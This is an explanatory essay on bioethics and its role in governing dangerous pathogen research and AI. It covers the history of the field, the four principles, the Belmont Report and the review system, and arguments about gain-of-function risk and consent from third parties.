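# The Role of Bioethics and Bioethicists in Biosecurity and AI Governance

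## What bioethics is and how it reaches policy

Bioethics is the study of ethical questions in medicine, the life sciences and public health. The term also covers the advisory profession that grew up around this study. Bioethicists helped write the rules for experiments on human beings. Because of that record, people now argue about whether bioethics should have a larger role in governing research on dangerous pathogens and the development of advanced artificial intelligence, and whether a larger role would make a disaster less likely. These are separate questions, since someone could think that ethics belongs in every decision about a deadly virus and still doubt that an ethicist on the committee would prevent an outbreak.

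According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the US administration issued a policy on 28 July 2026 that ends federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property, and the dispute concerns work that makes pathogens more dangerous. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the policy also alludes to the risks of AI in biology but does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the funding ban will leave the country less ready for the next outbreak. The disagreement is partly about virology and partly about how much risk the benefits justify, a question bioethicists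 study.

### Where the field came from

In the 1920s the German pastor Fritz Jahr used the word "bioethics" for a more compassionate attitude towards animals and plants. In 1970 the American biochemist Van Rensselaer Potter, who did not know of Jahr's work, used it for a "science of survival" that would guide decisions in a looming environmental crisis, as *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK* recounts. Potter's concern was close to present worries about catastrophe, but the field that took over the name focused mostly on hospitals and the ethics of medical research.

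Bioethics took shape as a field in the United States in the late 1960s. Doctors had largely regulated themselves, and critics were attacking that arrangement over human experiments and new medical technology. *What Can History Do for Bioethics?* (Wilson, 2011) lists philosophers, theologians, lawyers, sociologists, clinicians and biomedical scientists among the early participants. Daniel Callahan and Willard Gaylin founded the research institute now called the Hastings Center for Bioethics in 1969, and Georgetown University opened the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971. By the middle of the decade philosophers had become the dominant group, and they treated bioethics as applying ethical theory to medical dilemmas. Sociologists complained that this approach left out the settings where the dilemmas arise, and social scientists took a larger part in the field from the 1990s.

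In Britain, where the field emerged in the 1980s, the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired a government inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology. She denied that moral experts existed. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, formed in 1991 with her support, included philosophers, lawyers, clinicians, theologians, businessmen and journalists.

Historians disagree about what the early bioethicists achieved. *Enhancing the African bioethics initiative* repeats a familiar account that traces the field to research scandals, advances in medical technology and the civil rights movement. Wilson reports a less flattering account from the historian Tina Stevens, who argued that bioethics lasted in institutions because it defused the challenges of the 1960s. In her account, bioethicists wrote guidelines for technologies they largely accepted as inevitable. Wilson thinks it too simple to cast bioethicists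 as either radical critics of medicine or apologists for it. But if Stevens is even partly right, a government that brings bioethicists into pathogen research or AI should perhaps expect better-managed projects rather than fewer projects.

### Why "bioethicist" is not a licensed profession

A bioethicist researches, teaches or advises on bioethics, and needs no licence to do so. In *Is bioethics ok?*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's podcast, Emily Largent, who heads the division of medical ethics at the University of Pennsylvania's medical school, said that no single credential makes someone a bioethicist. Mentors had warned her that everybody knows what a lawyer is but nobody knows what a bioethicist is, which is probably why she went to law school. Govind Persad, a law professor and the other guest, added that some people are called bioethicists only because a reporter or a community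 hospital had a reason to use the title. *IEEN workshop report* describes a workshop at which Richard Ashcroft of Queen Mary, University of London, who held a post as a bioethicist, began by declaring that he was not one.

The closest thing to a qualification in bioethics is the HEC-C, a voluntary certificate for clinical ethics consultants, who advise hospital staff and families on hard cases. The examination for it has been available since 2018. Relias Media's *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* put the number of US consultants at more than 27,000, of whom 779 had earned the certificate by June 2023. By August 2026 the certificate's directory listed 1,010 people, according to *One Letter Apart* by Fox, who holds the certificate herself. The certificate covers work at the bedside, and Persad doubted that it would prepare anyone to advise even on clinical research. An official who wants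 an ethicist to advise on engineered viruses or AI models therefore has no certificate to ask for and has to judge the person. Researchers who survey the field also have to decide whom to count as a bioethicist.

### The four principles

The best-known method in the field comes from two American philosophers. Beauchamp and Childress (1979), in *Principles of biomedical ethics*, set out four principles for medicine and research:

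- Respect for autonomy: let people make their own informed and voluntary choices, and give them the information they need to do so.
- Non-maleficence: do not inflict harm.
- Beneficence: prevent harm, do good, and weigh the possible goods of an action against its possible harms.
- Justice: distribute benefits and burdens fairly.

The Belmont Report, a US commission's statement on human-subjects research from the same year, has three principles because it places the duty not to harm under beneficence. Beauchamp and Childress separated the two. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, they held that ordinary morality treats duties not to injure people as stricter than duties to help them. If the duty not to harm is stricter, a laboratory that might cause an outbreak but might also contribute to a vaccine needs more than an even balance of expected lives saved and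 lost to justify its work.

Reasoning from a few such general principles is called principlism, a label that began as an insult, according to the encyclopedia entry *Principlism*. None of the four principles outranks the others. Each is a *prima facie* duty, meaning it binds unless a stronger duty conflicts with it in the case at hand.

McCormick's *Principles of Bioethics* gives a standard example of such a conflict. An adult Jehovah's Witness is bleeding and will die without a transfusion, which her religion forbids. Giving the blood would follow the principle of beneficence, but respecting her autonomy means letting her refuse it. The physician explains plainly what refusal will mean and then, by law and by custom, accepts her decision. If the patient is instead a ten-year-old whose parents refuse the transfusion, a judge in Washington and some other US states can override them, and the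 child gets the blood. The same principles apply in both cases, but the adult bears the consequences of her own choice, while the child would bear the consequences of the parents' choice.

Critics question how principlism decides which principle should prevail when two conflict. The philosopher Bernard Gert and his colleagues, whose objections McCormick summarises, argued that most of the principles only remind people of things to consider, and that principlists have no agreed method for settling conflicts. Shea (2020), in *Forty Years of the Four Principles*, calls principlism probably the most popular framework in biomedical ethics but argues that it lacks a theory of what is good for people. Without one, he thinks, nobody can say what counts as a benefit or why one principle should outweigh another. Beauchamp and Childress never claimed to offer a complete moral theory. The gap matters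 little in the transfusion case because law and medical custom fill it, but there may be no settled custom for a new kind of virus or AI system.

### Terms for dangerous biology

A family living near a virology laboratory faces third-party risk, which is risk that research imposes on people who are not its subjects and have not consented. In *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, Resnik (2024) distinguishes laboratory workers, who can agree to the hazards of their job, from neighbours and the wider public, who may never have agreed to any risk. Since researchers cannot obtain consent from every resident of a city, he proposes democratic decision-making as a substitute. His own examples show that it is an imperfect one. Many residents of Manhattan, Kansas, strongly opposed a high-containment animal disease laboratory in their town, but it is unclear whether they had much effect on the government's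 decision beyond delaying the project.

Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. In 2003–2004 the SARS virus escaped twice from a laboratory in Beijing, infecting nine people and killing one. Biosecurity means preventing the theft, misuse or deliberate release of such agents or of knowledge about them. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, were a failure of biosecurity. The FBI eventually named a US Army biodefence researcher as the suspect.

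Dual-use research, such as the reconstruction of the extinct 1918 influenza virus, is done for good ends but has results that could also be used to cause serious harm. Publishing it can create an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Resnik describes a California team that published a paper on a novel botulinum toxin in 2014 but withheld part of the genetic sequence, because no effective treatment existed and someone might have used the sequence to make a weapon.

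Catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills a large part of humanity or does lasting damage to civilisation. Authors set the threshold in different places. COVID-19 has killed over seven million people, and the 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 million, under 3 per cent of the people then alive. If the threshold is a tenth of humanity, neither pandemic counts. Under that threshold, evidence that bioethicists improve the handling of ordinary outbreaks or laboratory accidents does not by itself show that they lower catastrophic risk.

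### Three channels of influence

When people say that bioethics should have more influence, they may mean its ideas, the people who practise it, or the committees and offices that review research. Each reaches policy in a different way.

Ideas reach policy when officials write them into rules. In 2017 the US health department adopted a framework for deciding whether to fund work on enhanced pandemic pathogens. One of its principles concerned replacing a dangerous experiment with an alternative (Evans 2018, *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*). Evans, a philosopher, criticized this principle for not addressing how quite different experiments can serve the same values. An idea written into a rule applies even when no ethicist is present, but only while the rule lasts. The Biden administration revised the federal policies on such research in May 2024, and the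 2026 policy replaces that revision, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies.

Bioethicists influence policy by sitting on official bodies or advising them. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the US government set up in 2004, has had ethicists as members and speakers, although Resnik finds that most of its discussion stayed on scientific and technical matters. No ethicist attended when US agencies met in October 2020 to plan better biosafety. Resnik is a bioethicist arguing for more bioethics, so his reading of the minutes is not neutral, but the attendance list for the 2020 meeting leaves little room for interpretation.

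The last channel is copying institutions from medicine. The model is the institutional review board (IRB), a US committee that must approve most federally funded research on human subjects before it starts; other countries call it a research ethics committee. IRBs apply the Common Rule, the shared federal regulation on such research, which US agencies adopted in 1991 and revised in the 2010s. Institutional biosafety committees, which guidelines from 1976 required at institutions with federal money for recombinant DNA work, are similar. Each must have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution, and IRBs must have outside members too. Resnik points out that such committees are limited because, by the time a study reaches the local committee, someone else has already decided that the work deserves funding.

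Such regulations, committees and compliance offices make up institutionalised research ethics, and most of the people who staff the committees and offices are not bioethicists. Much of the debate over bioethics conflates this system with bioethics itself. Pierson and Gibert suspect that people who dislike a policy, such as one on organ donation, assume that bioethicists favour it and blame them for it. A slow IRB is evidence about IRBs, but it is weaker evidence about what bioethicists believe and weaker still about whether the four principles are sound.

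### The positions in the dispute

Those who want bioethicists more involved argue that seemingly technical decisions contain moral judgements. Resnik notes that experts' estimates of the accident risk from the best-known gain-of-function experiments, on H5N1 bird flu, differed by several orders of magnitude. He regards the decision about how cautious to be under that much uncertainty as ethical rather than scientific.

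One group of opponents argues that ethics review does harm by delaying research. In Pierson and Gibert's summary of the complaint, the rules are well meant, but the harm goes unnoticed because the patients who would have benefited never learn of the treatment they missed. Opponents often cite human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect consenting volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. Some critics conclude that bioethics has done more harm than good.

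Other opponents say that bioethics is the wrong tool. Its methods developed around doctors and patients, or researchers and volunteers, where an identifiable person can consent or refuse. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes its developers' control threatens everyone at once, so these opponents think the useful work is in engineering, security and law.

These objections are less compatible than they may seem. The complaint about delay assumes that ethics review has the power to slow research, and anyone who wants certain pathogen experiments or AI projects to go slower might want it to have that power.

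## How the Belmont Report shaped research oversight

Between 1966 and 1991, American ethics committees gained, in stages, the power to hold up a study. They were already at work when the Belmont Report, to which people often trace that power, came out in 1979. How much the report achieved matters to anyone who hopes that a new statement of principles would rein in pathogen research or AI. If the committees' power came mostly from Congress and federal money, such a statement would not be enough on its own.

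### From Nuremberg to Tuskegee

In August 1947 the judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg for experiments on concentration camp prisoners set out the Nuremberg Code, a list of ten conditions for research on human beings. The first is that the subject must consent voluntarily. In June 1964 the World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, which put more weight on the doctor's duty to do good. No American agency enforced either document, and *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles* (Nagai, Nakazawa and Akabayashi, 2022) points out that neither dealt fully with children or with adults who cannot decide for themselves.

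The US government gave its rules on human research some force by attaching them to grants. In 1966 the US Public Health Service, the parent agency of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), required institutions seeking its funding to have a committee review each study on human subjects. NIH issued a guide for those institutions in 1971. In May 1974 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, now the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), made the policy a federal regulation.

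In the Tuskegee syphilis study, which began in 1932, Public Health Service doctors followed poor black men with syphilis in Macon County, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. *The Belmont Report at 40* (Adashi, Walters and Menikoff, 2018) describes a stunned country learning of the study in the summer of 1972, after the doctors had deliberately left hundreds of men untreated for 40 years. The study had continued for six years after the service began requiring committee review at the institutions it funded.

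Tuskegee helped prompt Congress to set up a commission on research ethics two years later, but it was not the only cause. Michael Yesley, the lawyer who directed the commission's staff, recalled in HHS's *Interview with Michael Yesley* (2004) that one shocking story after another had reached Senator Edward Kennedy's health subcommittee. He also mentioned the physician Henry Beecher, who had documented many suspect medical studies. Albert Jonsen, a member of the commission, denied in HHS's *Interview with Albert R. Jonsen* (2004) that Congress had formed it to deal with Tuskegee, saying that a separate panel had already done that. According to the physician Robert Levine in HHS's *Interview with Robert J. Levine* (2004), the standard example of evil research in the 1970s was still the Nazi experiments, which Tuskegee later replaced.

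### A commission that the government had to answer

In July 1974, Congress passed the National Research Act (*Public Law 93-348*, 1974), which required any institution applying for a Public Health Service grant for human research to show that it had an institutional review board. The act gave the health department 240 days to write the regulations. It also created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Congress made the boards compulsory without waiting for the commission's advice, but it asked the commission, among other things, how to monitor them.

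The secretary of the department had to pick eleven commissioners from fields including medicine, law, theology and public affairs. Exactly five had to have done research on human subjects, one short of a majority. Two commissioners were ethics teachers. Jonsen was then a Catholic priest and a professor at a San Francisco medical school, and Karen Lebacqz taught Christian ethics. The commission also included three lawyers and Dorothy Height, the president of the National Council of Negro Women.

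Hardly anyone involved in the Belmont Report, the best-known achievement of American bioethics, was a bioethicist by training. It was largely the work of doctors and lawyers who learned the subject on the job. Jonsen recalled that only two people in the country held a post like his. Levine, a special consultant to the commission, had taken no ethics courses apart from some related ones as an undergraduate. Yesley described his background in bioethics as "nada". The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who was about to publish the four principles with Childress, joined the staff partway through.

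The commission could hold hearings and obtain information from any federal agency, but it could not make rules. Its leverage came from the duties the act gave the secretary, who had to publish each recommendation and invite comments within 60 days of receiving it. The secretary then had another 180 days to decide whether to act on it and had to publish the reasons for any refusal. Beauchamp told HHS that the staff knew their reports on specific subjects would carry weight, because the department would have to turn them into law or explain why it had not. Congress added some pressure by barring the department from supporting most research on living fetuses until the commission had made recommendations about it.

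The commission usually studied one group of subjects at a time, such as prisoners or children. It collected facts and opinions from scientists, sociologists and philosophers, and spent perhaps half its budget on outside work. It then drafted recommendations at a large table where, Yesley said, staff and commissioners all spoke. He remembered that they agreed on what to recommend much more easily than on why, and that the search for a rationale "drove everyone crazy". If he is right, the commissioners often knew what they wanted to do before they could justify it, and did not simply derive their recommendations from the principles.

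Jonsen and Levine both said that most of the recommendations became regulations. When the department tried to make drastic changes to the rules on children, the commission was still in office and objected, and according to Levine the department gave way. In September 1978 the commission criticised rules on review boards that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed a month earlier. The FDA withdrew them and in 1979 proposed a version that matched the health department's. But the recommendations on people in mental institutions never became final regulations, which Levine thought was because the commission had disbanded. The duty to answer the commission seems to have worked best while the commission still existed.

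This kind of influence can also do harm. Levine thought the report on prisoners was perhaps the commission's worst. The commissioners set strict conditions for research in prisons, expecting drug companies to pay for better prisons to keep their studies going. Consultants who had been prisoners warned that the companies would leave instead, and Levine said that they did. When the commission visited Jackson State Prison, the head of an inmates' committee said the research unit was the only place there where people did not die, and asked what the commission had come to protect the inmates from. Levine had criticised the report at the time, so he was defending an old position, but Beauchamp also disliked the report.

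### The three principles

Congress had also asked the commission to identify the basic principles behind ethical research. The commissioners spent four days on this in February 1976 at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont Conference Center. Nagai and colleagues found in the records that Lebacqz proposed seven principles there. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher on the staff, wanted an eighth on protecting the weak and the powerless, and the behavioural biologist Joseph Brady reduced the list to three.

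Toulmin wrote the first draft of the Belmont Report, and Beauchamp then took over. At the time, Beauchamp thought Yesley had given him the job because he was new and nobody else wanted it. The commissioners found his version "too philosophical" and had him remove references to classical philosophers such as Kant and Mill. Beauchamp guessed that all the commissioners' formal discussion of the report would fill fewer than 100 pages of transcript.

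The finished text, which HHS now publishes as *Read the Belmont Report*, takes less than an hour to read. It sets out three principles and one practice derived from each.

Respect for persons requires researchers to treat people who can decide for themselves as autonomous and to protect people who cannot. In practice this means informed consent, which requires information, comprehension and voluntariness. The Belmont Report suggests telling subjects what a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know, which may be more than a patient would want because the volunteer does not need the procedure. Researchers may withhold part of a study's design only if the study cannot work otherwise, the withheld part carries no more than minimal risk, and they have a plan to tell the subjects afterwards where appropriate.

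Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. The report applies this principle through an assessment of risks and benefits. It says reviewers should first ask whether the study rests on valid assumptions, then determine what could go wrong, how likely and how bad it would be, and whether a safer method would answer the same question. The report acknowledges that reviewers will rarely have numbers for this. The assessment includes effects on families and society as well as on subjects, though risks to subjects normally carry special weight. Under the regulations, however, review boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of research.

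Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits, and in practice it means selecting subjects fairly. The Belmont Report observes that in the nineteenth century, poor patients on hospital wards served as subjects while private patients received most of the improved care. A review board should ask whether researchers chose a group because the research question concerns it or because its members were easy to recruit and manipulate. Researchers should also turn to some groups before others, such as adults before children.

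Jonsen applied all three principles to the Tuskegee study. The men did not give informed consent, and as Levine put it, the researchers told them lies instead. The study brought the men no benefit and left them with a disease that can damage the heart and the brain. When an effective treatment became generally available, the researchers withheld it to avoid interrupting the project. A review board would also have asked what anyone could learn from the study, which Jonsen thought was badly designed because it mixed men who had already received some treatment with men who had received none. Finally, the researchers used poor rural black men to study a disease that was not confined to them. Even if the doctors had explained everything and the men had agreed, it would still have been wrong to withhold the treatment and unfair to ask only poor black men to go without it.

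The report does not rank its principles, but Beauchamp said they are unequal in practice. Respect for persons works as a threshold, because a study cannot start without adequate consent from the subject or someone acting for the subject. Beneficence comes next, and justice is a distant third. Jonsen gave a historical reason for the same order. Researchers had often cited the good of society to justify using people without regard to their rights, and writers the commission knew well, such as Hans Jonas and Jay Katz, had rejected that argument. The commission was mainly protecting individuals from claims others made in society's name.

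### Whether the report created the review system

In a press release for the Belmont Report's 25th anniversary, HHS (2004) said that the report had articulated the founding principles for federal protection of research subjects. McKee (2023) similarly writes in *Human Participants in AI Research* that the report "offered a foundation for the Common Rule" and proposes that AI researchers also build on it.

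The Belmont Report came too late to have created the review system. Committee review became a condition of Public Health Service grants ten years before the Belmont meeting. The department's regulation came out in May 1974 and the statute requiring review boards followed in July, both before the commission had met. The report's three principles also had a forerunner. In August 1975 the department's rules on fetal research included the commission's interim principles of minimising harm, treating classes of people fairly and requiring informed consent.

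The department and the FDA issued new rules on ethics review in January 1981, after the Belmont Report was published. Nagai and colleagues conclude that the report had no effect on the basic parts of these rules. They attribute the revision to the need to make the two agencies' requirements agree and to exempt studies with almost no risk. The 1979 proposal did not name the report, although the department mentioned it while completing the 1981 policy.

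Nagai and colleagues also found that people who had worked on the report disagreed sharply about its influence. They place Jonsen, Toulmin, the paediatrician Duane Alexander, the NIH official Charles McCarthy and the ethicist LeRoy Walters among those who saw an effect on federal regulation, and Levine, Beauchamp, Yesley and his deputy Barbara Mishkin among those who regarded the report as a general moral framework. Levine told HHS that none of the Belmont Report is in the regulations, which he said came from the commission's other recommendations.

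The interviews suggest a milder disagreement. Jonsen, whom Nagai and colleagues count as a believer in the report's effect, told HHS that it was secondary to the commission's main work of recommending regulations. Beauchamp, whom they count among the doubters, did not object when HHS's interviewer called the report "pretty clearly the basis for the regulations", and said only that this surprised him. Both men were recalling events from 25 years earlier, so their accounts are imperfect evidence. Jonsen remembered making the last cuts at his own typewriter in San Francisco, while Beauchamp remembered a last day of work on the wording in a meeting room at NIH. Jonsen also dated the exposure of the Tuskegee study to 1970, but it happened in 1972.

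Distinguishing the Belmont Report from the ideas in it resolves much of the dispute. Nagai and colleagues compare texts and dates, a method that can miss ideas transmitted in other ways. According to Beauchamp, the report set out principles the commission was already using in its other volumes, and he kept checking the draft against those volumes for inconsistencies. If those volumes became regulations, respect for persons, beneficence and justice could have entered federal law without anyone copying text from the Belmont Report. This possibility is consistent with both Levine's and Jonsen's accounts.

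Nagai and colleagues do find a clear effect in one case, gene therapy. In 1977 the commission proposed that when a local board could not settle whether a study on children was acceptable, a national body should judge it in public against the three principles. In 1982 a successor commission suggested that NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee do this for gene therapy. The committee appointed a working group that included Walters, and in the mid-1980s the group produced a list of seven questions for researchers. The questions covered the disease, alternative treatments, possible harms and benefits, fair selection of patients, consent and privacy. NIH approved the first trial in July 1990. The principles had a visible effect here because the committee turned them into questions that researchers had to answer to its satisfaction.

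### What gave the system its reach

Scandal made politicians willing to act. Beauchamp doubted that a commission would have existed without the earlier civil rights movement. He described Tuskegee as a big red flag in the background that did little to settle what the rules on children or prisoners should be.

The statute made the boards compulsory and required the department to respond to its advisers. Without the statute, the department could have ignored the commission's reports on children and prisoners.

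Review boards spread to universities and hospitals across the country because federal funding required them, and few research institutions could do without that funding. The Common Rule generally doesn't cover companies that pay for their own studies, although the FDA has separate regulations for trials of the products it oversees. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, used a language model to read the papers from two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. About a quarter of the papers that used human participants reported an independent ethics review, though some of the others may have had one without mentioning it. The Belmont principles had been public for more than 40 years by then, but awareness of them had not made reporting a review normal in a field where companies do much of the work.

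Local committees reviewed the protocols because no federal office could have read them all. The committees also changed the system's focus. Yesley complained to HHS that people in the field had stopped asking whether a study was fair and now argued about which regulation applied. Bernard Schwetz, who directed the federal office in charge of protecting research subjects, was more positive. In Clinical Trials Administrator's *OHRP director discusses Belmont Report impact*, he credited the report with keeping attention on ethics and not just on science or regulation. Schwetz was speaking for the system he ran, while Yesley had chaired review boards and had less reason to praise them.

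The Belmont Report's principles gave people involved in research oversight a common vocabulary. Yesley said that the report had "neither been ignored nor adopted", but people kept referring to it while some of the commission's other volumes were neglected. Jonsen partly credited the report's lasting influence to Beauchamp and Childress, whose textbook spread the same framework to the rest of medicine.

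The Belmont Report is a poor test of what a statement of principles can do alone. Before anyone read it, there was already a public scandal, a law, a grant budget and thousands of committee members, none of which a report can supply. A report can provide principles and vocabulary, and it can recommend rules, as the commission's other volumes did, but someone else has to be obliged to consider them.

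### The commissions that followed

Congress created the next body, known for short as the President's Commission, in November 1978 to study ethical problems in medical care as well as in research. It pressed the department to finish the rules on children, which came out in March 1983. In December 1981 the commission also recommended that federal agencies adopt a common core of the department's regulations. Almost ten years later, in June 1991, HHS and 14 other departments and agencies, among them Defense, Energy and NASA, did so by adopting the Common Rule.

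Work on revising the Common Rule began in 2011, and the new version took effect in 2018. Consent forms must now open with a concise summary of the key facts, many low-risk studies no longer need yearly review, and most federally funded studies at several American sites must use a single review board.

Presidents set up the next three commissions by executive order. In 1997, Bill Clinton's National Bioethics Advisory Commission recommended that Congress temporarily ban the use of cloning to create a child. In 2002, a majority of George W. Bush's President's Council on Bioethics wanted a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for research. Congress enacted neither proposal. Americans disagreed so strongly about embryos that a commission with firmer legal backing might have failed too. Barack Obama's Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues examined synthetic biology in 2010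 and advised the government to monitor the field rather than restrict it. None of the three commissions lasted a full year after the president who created it left office.

Some other countries have permanent national ethics councils. France set one up in 1983, and since 2011 French law has required it to organise a public debate before the government reforms the law on bioethics. The German Ethics Council operates under a 2007 law, and parliament and the federal government each propose half of its members. Both councils publish non-binding opinions, while research ethics committees approve or refuse individual studies.

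## The case for involving bioethicists

Supporters make four arguments for involving bioethicists in decisions about pandemic viruses or AI. These are separate from bioethicists' record in protecting research volunteers, which would not justify a role in these decisions even if it were good. Some of the arguments support more public participation, or more outsiders of any kind, but give little reason to involve bioethicists in particular.

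### Value judgements in risk decisions

Resnik argues that laboratory safety, which officials often treat as a technical job, raises ethical questions when people assess, manage and distribute risks.

Someone assessing a risk lists the possible harms and benefits, estimates how likely each one is, and then weighs them against each other. The weighing requires a view about how large a benefit would justify a given danger, which no experiment can supply. Resnik applies this to all work with dangerous pathogens, including work that leaves them unaltered. The SARS virus that escaped in Beijing was presumably unaltered. Scientists have argued for decades about whether to destroy the remaining stocks of smallpox, mostly without bioethicists.

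Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia, wrote *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) for NIH during a pause in federal funding for some of these experiments. The paper uses invented figures to work through a decision about H5N1 bird flu research. The research might lead to better ways of controlling a pandemic, but an accident or an attack might also start one.

| Outcome | Deaths | Chance without the research | Chance with the research |
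|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic, no new control measures | 100 million | 10% | 5% |
| Natural pandemic, new control measures | 40 million | 0 | 5% |
| Accident or attack, natural type of strain, no new measures | 100 million | 0 | 0.6% |
| Accident or attack, natural type of strain, new measures | 40 million | 0 | 0.4% |
| Accident or attack, more dangerous strain, no new measures | 2.5 billion | 0 | 0.06% |
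| Accident or attack, more dangerous strain, new measures | 1 billion | 0 | 0.04% |
| No pandemic | 0 | 90% | 88.9% |
| **Expected deaths** | | **10 million** | **9.66 million** |

Suppose two reviewers accept every number in the table. The first multiplies each death toll by its probability, adds up the results and approves the research because it saves 340,000 lives on average. The second rejects it because the worst case is 2.5 billion deaths with the research and 100 million without it. She is following a rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

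Selgelid thinks maximin is too cautious as a general rule, since it ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is and what people give up to avoid it. But the second reviewer can object to the research without a rule that extreme. If she counts each death in a billion-death disaster as a fifth worse than other deaths, perhaps because such a disaster could do lasting damage to civilisation, the research comes out worse, at the equivalent of 10.04 million deaths. She and the first reviewer disagree about how to weigh those deaths, so more virology would not settle the matter.

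Managing a risk involves similar choices. Laboratories operate at one of four biosafety levels. At the highest, people work in an isolated building or zone, often in full-body suits with their own air supply. Higher levels cost more, and the suits make the work harder. In 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier reported that his team had made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets. The team had worked one level below the top, with extra precautions that included vaccinating the staff. Selgelid records that some critics wanted such work done at the top level. Others answered that the precautions made it about as safe, and that requiring the top level everywhere would shut out poorer countries. Anyone who picks a level is weighing safety against cost and fairness, even if the written decision covers only equipment.

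One objection is that these values need not be a bioethicist's, and Selgelid largely agrees. He thinks that neither science nor ethics can settle how much risk a society should tolerate, and that policy should reflect the public's attitudes to risk. *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* reports interviews about trials in countries where the disease is already common. One African scientist considered most of the risks "more academic than real", while a researcher from a rich country stressed outcomes that were unlikely but severe. A bioethicist has no obvious authority to overrule either of them, but can point out that they are disagreeing about values, which a committee may miss if it thinks the dispute is scientific.

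The facts may also matter more than the values. If the 0.06 per cent in Selgelid's table were 0.08 per cent, the first reviewer would reject the research too. Real estimates differ by far more than that. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby put the chance of a laboratory causing a pandemic at between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent for each year of work. Fouchier calculated that, with his own precautions, one would occur every 33 billion years. No ethical theory can resolve this disagreement, though Resnik suspects that values contributed to it, because people who favour the research may underestimate its dangers and people who oppose it may overestimate them.

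### Risks to people who never agreed

The second argument, about third-party risk, starts from the premise that it is wrong to put people in serious danger without their consent or a good substitute for it. Getting consent from everyone a pandemic virus could endanger is impossible, so someone has to work out what substitute would be good enough.

The American rules on human research offer little guidance on risks to bystanders. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* notes that the federal regulations mention only a duty to minimise risks to the subjects, and that some writers doubt whether review boards should consider anyone else. A volunteer in a challenge trial must consent to being infected, but according to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, US rules set no specific limit on the risk to people outside the study and do not require researchers to get their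 consent. The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch finds this hard to reconcile with the idea that participants and bystanders matter equally.

Individual consent can't always be necessary, because people impose small risks on each other all the time, as drivers do on the residents of every street they use. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose view Selgelid discusses, holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to such risks, and that others may override this right only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person at risk. Traffic roughly passes this test, since most people at risk from cars also depend on the roads.

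Pathogen research passes Hansson's test less easily. Eyal, Leshabari and Sarker (2024), in *Dual-use research and research using enhanced pathogens in high-income countries*, argue that a pandemic might be worst in poorer countries, where many people live in crowded homes, and that most people there would wait many years for any medicines the research produced. Selgelid thinks Hansson's test is too strict if it forbids research that helps almost everyone because a few people gain nothing. In Selgelid's version, the risk becomes more acceptable as the system becomes fairer, so a rich country could strengthen the case for its experiments by sharing the vaccines they produce.

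Compensation is another candidate. *Pricing externalities to balance public risks and benefits of research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes putting a price on the danger. The government would commission a risk estimate or make laboratories buy liability insurance, and funders would add the price to the project's cost. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, which is one expected death. If the government valued a life at $10 million, the project would cost $10 million more. Scientists would still choose which projects to fund, the public would have a say on values, and risk experts would estimate the danger, but bioethicists would have no special role.

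A price may encourage caution, but it compensates poorly for the worst outcomes. No insurer could pay for hundreds of millions of deaths, and the people killed could not receive the money. Anderson, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *How Does and Should Tort Liability Affect High-Consequence Life Sciences Research?*, say that existing knowledge is limited on whether the threat of lawsuits makes laboratories safer.

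Resnik puts most weight on democratic authorisation. In his best example, the mosquito control district in the Florida Keys approached a company, Oxitec, in 2009 about releasing genetically modified male mosquitoes whose offspring die young. Early polls showed local support, but environmental groups campaigned against the trial and a petition gathered 165,000 signatures. The Food and Drug Administration gave permission in 2016. Later that year voters in the surrounding county approved the trials, but voters in Key Haven, the proposed site, did not. The company and the district eventually held the trials on other islands in the Keys.

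Critics of the process complained that three federal agencies had claimed authority over the trial in turn, and that the district had lectured residents instead of listening to them. Still, the people of Key Haven had a vote that counted. A local vote made sense because the mosquitoes were unlikely to affect anyone far away. A pandemic virus could spread from Kansas to Dhaka, so even a national referendum would leave out most of the people at risk.

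Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by nearly eliminating the risk. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* explains that researchers running challenge trials can either ask the people at risk or keep the volunteers in strict isolation while they are contagious, which brings the risk to outsiders close to zero. Isolation is hard on the volunteers, but they have agreed to it.

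Defenders of pathogen research can answer the whole argument by pointing out that stopping the research also exposes people to risk without their consent. In Selgelid's example, everyone faces a one-in-ten chance of a natural pandemic if the scientists do nothing. He borrows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection to the strongest form of the precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might be seriously dangerous. Since doing nothing might also be seriously dangerous, the principle forbids every option.

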